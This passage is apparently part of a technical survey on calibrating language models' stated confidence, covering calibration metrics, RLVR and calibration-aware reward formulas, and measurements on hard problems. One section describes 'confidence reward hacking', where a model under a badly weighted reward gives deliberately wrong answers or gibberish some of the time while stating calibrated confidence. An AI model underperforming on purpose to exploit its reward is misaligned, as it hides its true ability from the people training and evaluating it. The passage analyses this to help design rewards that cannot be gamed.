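# Calibration of language models on hard reasoning problems: reward design and reasoning capacity

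## Calibration, difficulty and three possible causes of overconfidence

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if, for example, rain falls on 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, when it states a probability that its answer is correct. These models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this overconfidence tends to grow with the difficulty of the task.

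Researchers now try to correct overconfidence in training by rewarding the model for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. How well this can work on hard problems depends on the cause of the overconfidence. The training reward may not penalise it. The model may lack the ability to solve the problems, or to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Or the reward and the ability may both be adequate, but the learning process may still fail to produce accurate confidence. These causes call for different remedies and, to some extent, affect the standard measures of calibration differently.

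### Stated confidence and the training of reasoning models

A model's verbalized confidence is the probability it writes out with its answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this confidence, which concerns one particular answer, from uncertainty, which it defines as the spread of belief over all possible answers. A model can write its confidence before or after it reasons, and the position determines what information the number can reflect. This distinction is central to *CALIBER* (2026). Models tend to give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

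Confidence should match the success probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to a given problem is correct. Researchers usually estimate p from repeated attempts, so a model that gets a problem right in 4 of 20 attempts has an estimated p of 0.2. A problem is hard for a model if the model's p on it is low, so the same problem may be hard for one model and easy for another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about a finished answer to a mathematics problem, even though the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1. On that reading, a stated confidence of 0.2 summarises what the model can work out about its own answer, and a stronger model could give a number closer to 0 or 1 for the same answer.

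Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the answer. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training.

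DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in RLVR. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same question, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each answer an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that comparing answers within the group saves memory because it removes the need for a separate network to estimate the expected reward.

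DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. On a problem with p = 0.2, a typical group has three right answers and thirteen wrong ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each wrong one about −0.5, regardless of the confidence the model wrote. On a much harder problem, the group may contain no right answers. All the advantages are then zero, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, and the group affects training only through a term that keeps the model close to a reference version. At p = 0.02, 72% of groups of 16 contain no right answers.

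### Four measures and one example

Suppose that a model attempts 100 hard problems and solves 20 of them. Three forecasters attach confidence to its answers in different ways:

- Forecaster A gives 0.9 every time.
- Forecaster B gives 0.2 every time.
- Forecaster C gives 0.6 on 25 problems, of which the model solved 15, and 0.067 (one in fifteen) on the other 75, of which it solved 5.

Accuracy is 20% in all three cases. Let $q_i$ be the confidence in answer i, let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of answers. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence value q, a fraction q of the answers given with that confidence are right.

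The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. It is 0.70 for A and zero for B and C. Expected calibration error (ECE) is more demanding. It sorts the answers into M bins $B_m$ by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

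Damani and colleagues use ten bins. All of A's answers fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.2 and confidence 0.9, so its ECE is 0.70. For B and C, confidence equals accuracy in every bin, so their ECE is zero. ECE takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* therefore reports the signed gap separately.

ECE also depends on the set of problems. If a model solves 20 of 100 hard problems and 90 of 100 easier ones, it solves 55% overall, so a forecaster that gives 0.55 on every problem has an ECE of zero. Yet the forecaster is overconfident by 0.35 on the hard problems and underconfident by 0.35 on the easier ones. A low ECE on a mixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard problems.

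The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

Forecaster A loses 0.01 on each of the 20 right answers and 0.81 on each of the 80 wrong ones, for an average loss of 0.65. The same arithmetic gives 0.16 for B and about 0.107 for C. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

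Discrimination is a separate matter from calibration. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, the formula is:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

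The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Forecaster C puts 15 right and 10 wrong answers in its high group, and 5 right and 70 wrong in its low group. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs, and the two tie in 500. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600, or about 0.81. For A and B every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. This makes it useful for verbalized confidence, which is often on the wrong scale.

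When a test includes several attempts at each question, AUROC pooled over all the attempts rewards a model for separating questions it can answer from questions it cannot. AUROC within a single question measures how well it separates good attempts from bad ones. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured both for a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe's within-question AUROC was about 0.65 on one model and 0.64 on another. It was lower than the pooled AUROC on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24.

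### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence. Group k has $n_k$ answers, all with confidence $P_k$, and a share $f_k$ of them is right. The mean squared error inside the group is:

$$f_k(1-P_k)^2 + (1-f_k)P_k^2 = (P_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$$

The term $(P_k - f_k)^2$ vanishes when the stated confidence matches the group's success rate. The term $f_k(1-f_k)$ is the variation of outcomes inside the group, and no choice of a single number for the group can remove it. Now let $\bar{o}$ be the overall success rate. The total variation of outcomes, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, equals the average variation inside groups plus the variation between them. Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

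$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which applies the decomposition to language models' self-reports, describes ECE as the absolute-error counterpart of reliability. Forecaster A has an ECE of 0.70 and a reliability term of 0.70², or 0.49. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the average, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This is different from the spread of belief that Hu and colleagues also call uncertainty.

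Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a more practical way to read these terms. Take a forecaster's numbers and replace each one with the success rate of its group. The improvement in the Brier score is the reliability term. The margin by which the corrected forecast beats a constant forecast of the overall success rate is the resolution term. (If confidences vary within a bin, the usual formulas leave a small remainder.)

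The correction replaces each of Forecaster A's 0.9s with 0.2, which turns A into B and improves the score from 0.65 to 0.16. Anyone who has the model's track record can make that correction. No such replacement turns B into C, because B treats all the problems alike and C sorts them. A fourth forecaster, D, sorts the problems exactly as C does but gives 0.95 and 0.85 where C gives 0.6 and 0.067.

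| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.9 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.650 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B: always 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C: 0.6 or 0.067 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.160 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.81 |
| D: 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.491 | 0.053 | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

A weak reasoner can therefore be perfectly calibrated. The model behind Forecaster B fails on four problems in five, but its stated confidence is accurate. Telling the 20 right answers from the 80 wrong ones, however, takes ability. A forecaster that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would have a Brier score of zero and an AUROC of 1, although the model would still have solved only 20 problems. Reasoning capacity here includes both the ability to solve problems, which determines the success rate, and the ability to recognise whether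 a solution is wrong, which determines how much resolution is possible.

Real models resemble all of these forecasters. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train a model of 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Its accuracy was 63.0%, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always claimed complete certainty would get the same figures, so this model closely resembles Forecaster A. Xi and colleagues report results closer to Forecaster D. Qwen3-14B answered 26.7% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812. Its confidence levels were badly off, but they ranked its answers fairly well. The probe on the same model's activations reached an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913.

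*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the contrast between B and C by comparing three sources of confidence. Their ECEs ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, too close to distinguish statistically, but a signal based on behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence. The exact ratio may not be reliable, because the pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each source. *CALIBER* reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because signals with similar ECEs can differ in this way.

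### Three candidate causes and what each predicts

One possible cause of overconfidence is that the reward does not penalise it. Under RLVR the expected reward for an answer is p, regardless of the stated confidence, so the four forecasters would all earn 20 points on the 100 problems. Damani and colleagues argue that this encourages confident guessing, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer and abstaining scores the same as an error. Hu and colleagues also list right-or-wrong scoring among the root causes of the problem, and add that RLVR's binary reward degrades calibration.

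The argument explains why overconfidence persists better than it explains why it arises, because a reward that ignores the stated confidence does not directly push it up. In the RLVR runs of Damani and colleagues, the model did not state a confidence during training, and the researchers asked for one only at test time. Still, if the missing penalty is the only cause, switching to a calibration reward, such as correctness minus a Brier penalty, should bring ECE close to zero, both on the hard problems alone and on the full set. AUROC should rise to whatever level the model's ability allows, so A in the example should become C.

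The second possible cause of overconfidence is limited capacity, both to solve problems and to recognise failure. A model that cannot solve the problems has low accuracy, but this alone does not make it overconfident, as Forecaster B shows. It becomes overconfident when it also fails to recognise that it is failing. A calibration reward can teach such a model its average success rate and little more. ECE should then fall while AUROC stays near its old level, as in a change from Forecaster A to Forecaster B. If the model cannot even tell hard problems from easy ones, the best it can do on the mixed set of 200 is to give a confidence of 0.55 on every problem. Even with a perfect calibration reward, it would then remain overconfident by 0.35 on the hard half, although ECE on the whole set would be zero.

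In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search news articles and give probabilities for future events. They prove that the shortfall from the ideal forecast is the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the difference between what all the available evidence supports and what the evidence the model gathered supports. The reporting gap is the difference between what the gathered evidence supports and the probability the model states. In a reasoning problem, the information gap corresponds loosely to the difference between what an ideal checker could conclude about an answer and what this model can conclude. The match is loose because a mathematics problem usually hides no evidence, and the model lacks computation instead. A calibration reward can close the reporting gap directly, but it can close the information gap only if the model gets better at checking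 its work. Ye and colleagues also note that an improvement in the total score does not show which gap has shrunk.

The third possible cause is the learning process. Even if the reward is highest for calibrated confidence and the model is able to produce it, training may not get there, for example because the model explores too little. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before any calibration training and found that fewer than 5% of confidences were below 0.5. They show that training promotes a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already produces it.

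On a problem with p = 0.2, if a model gives a confidence of 0.9 in 98% of its attempts and 0.2 in the other 2%, the push towards 0.2 is about a thirteenth of what it would be with an even split. Under a calibration reward, a group of 16 wrong answers can still provide a training signal, because lower confidence earns a smaller penalty. But if all 16 answers have a confidence of 0.9, their rewards are equal and the signal disappears. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a calibration reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve. In their tests on mathematics benchmarks, however, AUROC averaged 82.4 on a scale of 100, against 73.2 after ordinary RLVR.

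The training algorithm can also distort calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small model to predict the outcomes of gene experiments, using the same proper reward with several algorithms. Standard GRPO produced a model with an ECE of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.69. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and two other algorithms each produced a model with an ECE of 0.04 or less and an AUROC of 0.72.

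"Overconfident" in that study means too extreme in either direction. If an event has a true probability of 0.2 and a model's forecasts cluster around 0.2, small differences between forecasts change a Brier reward about four times as much when the event happens as when it does not. Dividing by the spread of rewards therefore reduces the weight of the rarer outcome, and by the formula of Ye and colleagues the effective target drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. On a hard problem, this would push the model towards too little confidence. However, both analyses assume a single outcome shared by the whole group, whereas in a reasoning problem each sampled answer is right or wrong on its own. Experiments are needed to determine the direction of the distortion in that case.

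| Candidate cause | ECE after a change of reward | AUROC after a change of reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reward has no penalty for overconfidence | Falls close to zero, on hard problems too | Rises to the level the model's ability allows |
| The model cannot solve the problems | Falls close to zero, with accuracy still low | Depends on how well the model recognises errors |
| The model cannot recognise its errors | Falls overall, but may stay high on hard problems | Stays near its old level |
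| The learning process falls short | Stays high, or falls as the average confidence shifts | Stays flat until the algorithm or starting point changes |

A lower ECE with a flat AUROC is equally consistent with a model that cannot recognise its errors and one that can but has not explored enough confidence values to express this. Changing the reward cannot distinguish the two. That requires an experiment that keeps the reward fixed and changes how the model learns, or a direct test of whether the model has information about its errors. A rising AUROC is also ambiguous, because a calibration reward may bring out an ability the model already had or train a new habit of checking. The causes can also act together, and their relative contributions may differ between a problem with p = 0.4 and one with p = 0.02.

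## What scoring theory says about rewarding confidence on hard problems

Of the three possible causes of overconfidence, the reward is the easiest to study without training a model. The reward formula alone determines which stated confidence earns the most on a problem with success probability p, and whether an honest attempt earns more than giving up. Some plausible formulas work well on easy problems but fail on hard ones.

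### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(q, z) to a forecaster who states confidence q when the outcome is z. Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is:

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

Let q be a model's stated confidence in an answer, p the probability that the answer is right, and z the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule is proper if q = p gives the lowest expected penalty for every p, and strictly proper if no other q does equally well. The Brier penalty, (q − z)², is proper because its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), an identity behind Murphy's decomposition, which is lowest at q = p. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper, with a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

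Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. The absolute error |q − z| has expected value p + q(1 − 2p), which rises with q whenever p is below 0.5. On a problem with p = 0.2, a forecaster who states 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.32, but one who states 0 expects 0.2. A model trained on this penalty would learn to state 0 on every problem with p below 0.5 and 1 on every problem with p above 0.5.

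### The RLCR reward

A proper scoring rule gives a model no reason to solve problems. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt with accurate confidence costs p(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 costs nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with the usual reward for correctness, and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

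$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected correctness reward is p, and subtracting the expected Brier penalty gives:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, a model that reports its confidence accurately gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. These are the two parts of the RLCR theorem.

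Damani and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a right answer earns λ and the penalty is any proper scoring rule S. The proof printed in their appendix drops several signs, but the result holds. Let W(p) be the expected reward of a model that states q = p:

$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

A small rise in p changes W in two ways: it makes a right answer more likely, and it changes the stated confidence. The second effect is zero, because q = p already minimises the expected penalty and the penalty is flat at its minimum. The first effect leaves:

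$$W'(p) = \lambda - \bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the extra penalty for a right answer over a wrong one at the same confidence. It is positive at low confidence, where a right answer contradicts the forecast. The reward for correctness, λ, must be at least as large as this extra penalty at every p, or the model can gain by becoming less accurate. For the Brier penalty, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest sufficient reward. The slope of the expected reward with respect to accuracy is then 2p.

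### The incentives at p = 0.05

If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, its expected reward under RLVR is 0.05 whatever confidence it states. Under RLCR, its expected reward is 0.0025 if it states a confidence of 0.05 and −0.72 if it states 0.9. The difference is (0.9 − 0.05)², so RLCR heavily penalizes severe overconfidence even on very hard problems. Small errors have little effect, since stating 0.1, twice the true success rate, lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025.

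On hard problems, RLCR gives a much weaker incentive to find the correct answer than RLVR does. If the probability of a correct answer, p, rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the expected reward rises by 0.01 under RLVR but by only 0.0011 under RLCR with accurate confidence. The slope is 1 under RLVR and 2p, or about 0.1 here, under RLCR. Above p = 0.5, expected reward rises faster with accuracy under RLCR than under RLVR. These results follow from the reward formulas and are not experimental findings.

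The weakness comes from the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, which is 2q at stated confidence q. This difference is 1.8 for a model that states 0.9, and 0.1 for a model that states 0.05. A model that has learned to state calibrated confidence on hard problems therefore gains less reward from solving them than an overconfident model does.

GRPO can remove this weaker incentive on hard problems. If every answer in a group has the same confidence, the rewards take only two values, which are 2q apart. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 2q and gives each answer the same advantage as under RLVR. If the confidences vary, the factor only partly cancels. Damani and colleagues left out the division because they thought doing so might help with extreme miscalibration, so the incentive remains weaker on hard problems in their set-up.

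### Formulas that reward deliberate failure

The Brier penalty improves calibration, but giving it too much weight can reward deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. With weight k, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − kp(1 − p). Doubling the penalty (k = 2) makes this 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a reward of zero, so it scores higher on any problem that the model would sometimes solve but usually fail.

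Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. Adding log loss to the correctness reward creates the same problem. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then:

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

If the reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus the log score of the stated confidence p, a calibrated model's expected reward is negative below p ≈ 0.648. At a stated confidence of 0.05, a right answer scores about −2.0 and a wrong one about −0.05, so the model is penalized more for being right. Damani and colleagues attribute this to log loss having no upper bound. As p approaches 0, the penalty for an unexpected right answer exceeds any fixed reward for correctness.

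The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt with accurate confidence. Giving up by submitting a wrong answer with confidence 0 earns zero under all five formulas.

| Reward | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 | Giving up pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.800 | Never |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.0025 | 0.090 | 0.640 | Never |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | −0.045 | −0.120 | 0.480 | Below p = 0.5 |
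| Correctness minus log loss | −0.149 | −0.311 | 0.300 | Below p ≈ 0.648 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.048 | −0.210 | −0.160 | Whenever p is below 1 |

A model can gain from a faulty formula by giving up only some of the time. Tan and colleagues describe a model that could solve a problem with probability c but scores higher if it solves it with some lower probability p. It can make a real attempt with probability p/c, write gibberish the rest of the time, and always state p as its confidence. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy is lower than it could be. They warn that this may happen on only some problems, so overall accuracy can rise during training and hide it.

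Below a second threshold, even a small loss of accuracy increases the reward. This threshold is p = 0.25 under the doubled Brier penalty and about 0.27 under log loss. Between the two thresholds, a model gains from a slight improvement but would gain more from giving up. At p = 0.3 under the doubled penalty, for example, the reward rises with accuracy, but the honest reward is −0.12, which is less than the zero the model would get by giving up. Whether training leads a model in this range to improve or to give up may depend on which behaviours it happens to try. Tan and colleagues observed hacking in some of their training runs, and when it was selective, it occurred mostly on harder questions.

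A smaller weight can make log loss safe in practice. Tan and colleagues show that with a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the slope is negative only at confidences below 1/203. The lowest confidence a model could express in their experiments was 1/202, so no model could express a confidence in that range.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues also ask which formulas are safe in general. They let a right answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), where both are smooth functions of the stated confidence. This covers more cases than a fixed reward minus a penalty, because the bonus for correctness can itself depend on confidence. They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three requirements:

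- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- The expected reward, p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q), is highest at q = p.
- The expected reward at q = p rises with p.

The second requirement links the two functions. At the best confidence the derivative of the expected reward must be zero, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p. This means that a single function h determines both slopes:

$$h(q) = \frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q}$$

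The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is then (q − p)h(q). If h is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards. The third requirement depends on the slope of the honest reward W(p), which is f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a designer needs to check it only there.

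A reward is therefore weakly non-hackable, which allows ties, if h exists, h is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0. If h is always negative, the reward is strictly non-hackable, and honesty with full effort is the only optimal strategy. RLVR has h = 0, so it is only weakly non-hackable. It never rewards a deliberate error, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. RLCR has h = −2 and is strictly non-hackable. If the Brier penalty is given a different weight k, the reward still meets the three conditions for any k up to 1.

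In practice, models state confidence in discrete steps. Tan and colleagues prove that the best available value is then either the step just below p or the one just above it. For a model that uses multiples of 5%, the best confidence under RLCR on a problem with p = 0.02 is 0. At exactly 0, right and wrong answers both receive zero reward, so the model has no incentive to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues avoid exact zeros in their experiments by converting a stated 0 to 1/202.

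### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

All strictly non-hackable rewards have the same best confidence, q = p, but they differ in how much they penalise overstating or understating it. Under RLCR the penalty is (q − p)², so on a problem with p = 0.5, stating 0.7 and stating 0.3 both incur a penalty of 0.04. Tan and colleagues define a reward as having an overconfidence bias if it penalises overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if the reverse holds.

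The paper's rewards range from overconfident to underconfident. RLVR is at the overconfident end, followed by the Overconfidence-k family, which approaches RLVR as k grows. RLCR is in the middle. Next come Underconfidence-k, the mirror image of Overconfidence-k, and then the Brier-log hybrid at the underconfident end, with f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q). In the example with p = 0.5, the hybrid lowers the expected reward by 0.055 for stating 0.7 instead of 0.5, and by 0.032 for stating 0.3. With Overconfidence-1000, the reductions are about 0.005 and 0.009.

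Tan and colleagues suggest that these biases may be useful when a model has limited capacity or when training has difficulty reaching the optimum. For hard problems, the formulas also imply a trade-off between discouraging overconfidence and encouraging solutions. The table shows both incentives, calculated from the formulas at p = 0.05. Under each reward, W(p) runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1.

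| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 instead of 0.05 | Slope of the honest reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0 | 1.00 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Correctness minus half the Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1.29 | 0.05 |

On this scale, any strictly non-hackable reward gives a weaker incentive than RLVR on the hardest problems. The slope of W(p) is f(p) − g(p), which rises with p under any such reward. If W goes from 0 to 1, the slope must average 1, so it has to start below 1, which is RLVR's slope. A designer can choose how steeply the incentive falls on those problems. Halving the Brier penalty is a simple compromise, since it keeps more than half of RLVR's slope and still subtracts 0.36 for severe overconfidence.

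### Error penalties and confidence thresholds

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

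Their alternative uses a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's chance of being right, p, is above the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. An equivalent scheme removes the penalty and gives t points for abstaining.

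Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered too often. All four scored below zero at those penalties, so they would have done better by declining every question. Because the questions were factual, the test is only indirect evidence about reasoning problems.

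A single threshold tests only whether confidence is above or below t. To reward an exact probability, a designer can average over many thresholds. Suppose that a stated confidence of q commits the model to answer at every threshold below q and to abstain at every threshold above it. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t. The total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are:

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

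The expected reward is then:

$$\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Every threshold below p adds to this total and every threshold above p subtracts from it, so the total is highest when q = p. Overconfidence makes a model answer at thresholds where it should abstain, and underconfidence does the reverse.

Some of the rewards already discussed come from particular choices of weights. Equal weight on all thresholds gives the Brier-log hybrid. The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q², which is RLCR. This declining weight offsets the very large penalties near t = 1, so a wrong answer with confidence 0.99 scores −0.98 under RLCR and about −3.6 under the hybrid.

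Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward is an average of this kind plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong ones, where the first is at least as large as the second. RLVR is the case with no weight on any threshold and a constant of 1 for a right answer. The exam rule of Kalai and colleagues and the reward of Damani and colleagues therefore both have this form.

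### What the theorems assume

The theorems identify the best behaviour, which a model may not reach during training. Under RLCR, an attempt with confidence q has an expected reward of q(2p − q), which is negative when q is more than twice p. On a problem with p = 0.05, a model that makes a real attempt and states 0.2 earns less on average than one that gives up and states 0. Making a real attempt and stating 0.05 would earn more than giving up, but only by 0.0025 on average. A model that rarely states low confidence on real attempts could therefore gain by giving up, even though the reward is strictly non-hackable. This too is a derivation.

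The more important assumption concerns p itself. In these theorems p is the probability of success given what the model can compute about its answer. Suppose that the model cannot distinguish between the problems in a group, whose success probabilities average $\bar{p}$. It has to choose its confidence in the same way for all of them, and its expected penalty for stating q is:

$$\bar{p}\,S(q,1) + (1-\bar{p})\,S(q,0)$$

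This expression depends only on the average success rate, so the best confidence under any strictly proper rule is $\bar{p}$, the group's base rate. For the mixed set of hard and easier problems, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.9, this is the 0.55 given earlier. Under RLCR, a model that always states 0.55 receives an average reward of 0.3025 per problem, compared with 0.425 for a model that can tell the halves apart. An improper rule could lower the stated confidence, but only by making the model more underconfident on the easier half.

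Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that when predictors are restricted to a family, such as all networks of a given size, even the one with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated. In their example, the probability of an outcome is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on a single number x. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these three levels, so its probabilities are wrong across much of the range. A constant forecast of 0.5 belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so minimising the loss does not select it.

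Błasiok and colleagues then prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. This holds because any miscalibrated predictor can be improved by the kind of correction that turned Forecaster A into Forecaster B.

For imperfect calibration they prove a version with numbers. Let G be the largest reduction in squared error that any gradual relabelling can achieve, meaning one whose adjustment changes no faster than the forecast itself. Let C be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that does not jump when forecasts shift slightly. Then:

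$$C^2 \le G \le 2C$$

For example, if the best gradual relabelling would improve the Brier score by only 0.01, C is at most 0.1. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as an informal explanation, that large networks are often calibrated because a few extra layers could carry out such a relabelling, so thorough training should leave little to gain from one. This explanation applies less directly to reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded only for the confidence values it samples.

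The guarantee covers the whole distribution of problems, not the hard ones separately. A model that states 0.55 confidence on every problem in the mixed set passes the test, because replacing 0.55 with any other single number would not lower its loss.

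## Measurements of calibration error as problems get harder

A reward formula determines which confidence is best for a model to state, but the confidence models actually state on hard problems has to be measured. This section covers measurements of released models that, as far as is known, were not trained with a calibration reward.

### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Researchers call this the hard-easy effect.

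The simplest explanation is statistical. Suppose that a forecaster's average confidence equals the average success probability, $\bar{p}$, but that confidence on each problem moves only part of the way with that problem's p:

$$q = \bar{p} + \beta\,(p - \bar{p}) + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1$$

The average gap between confidence and success probability at a given p is then:

$$q - p = (1-\beta)(\bar{p} - p)$$

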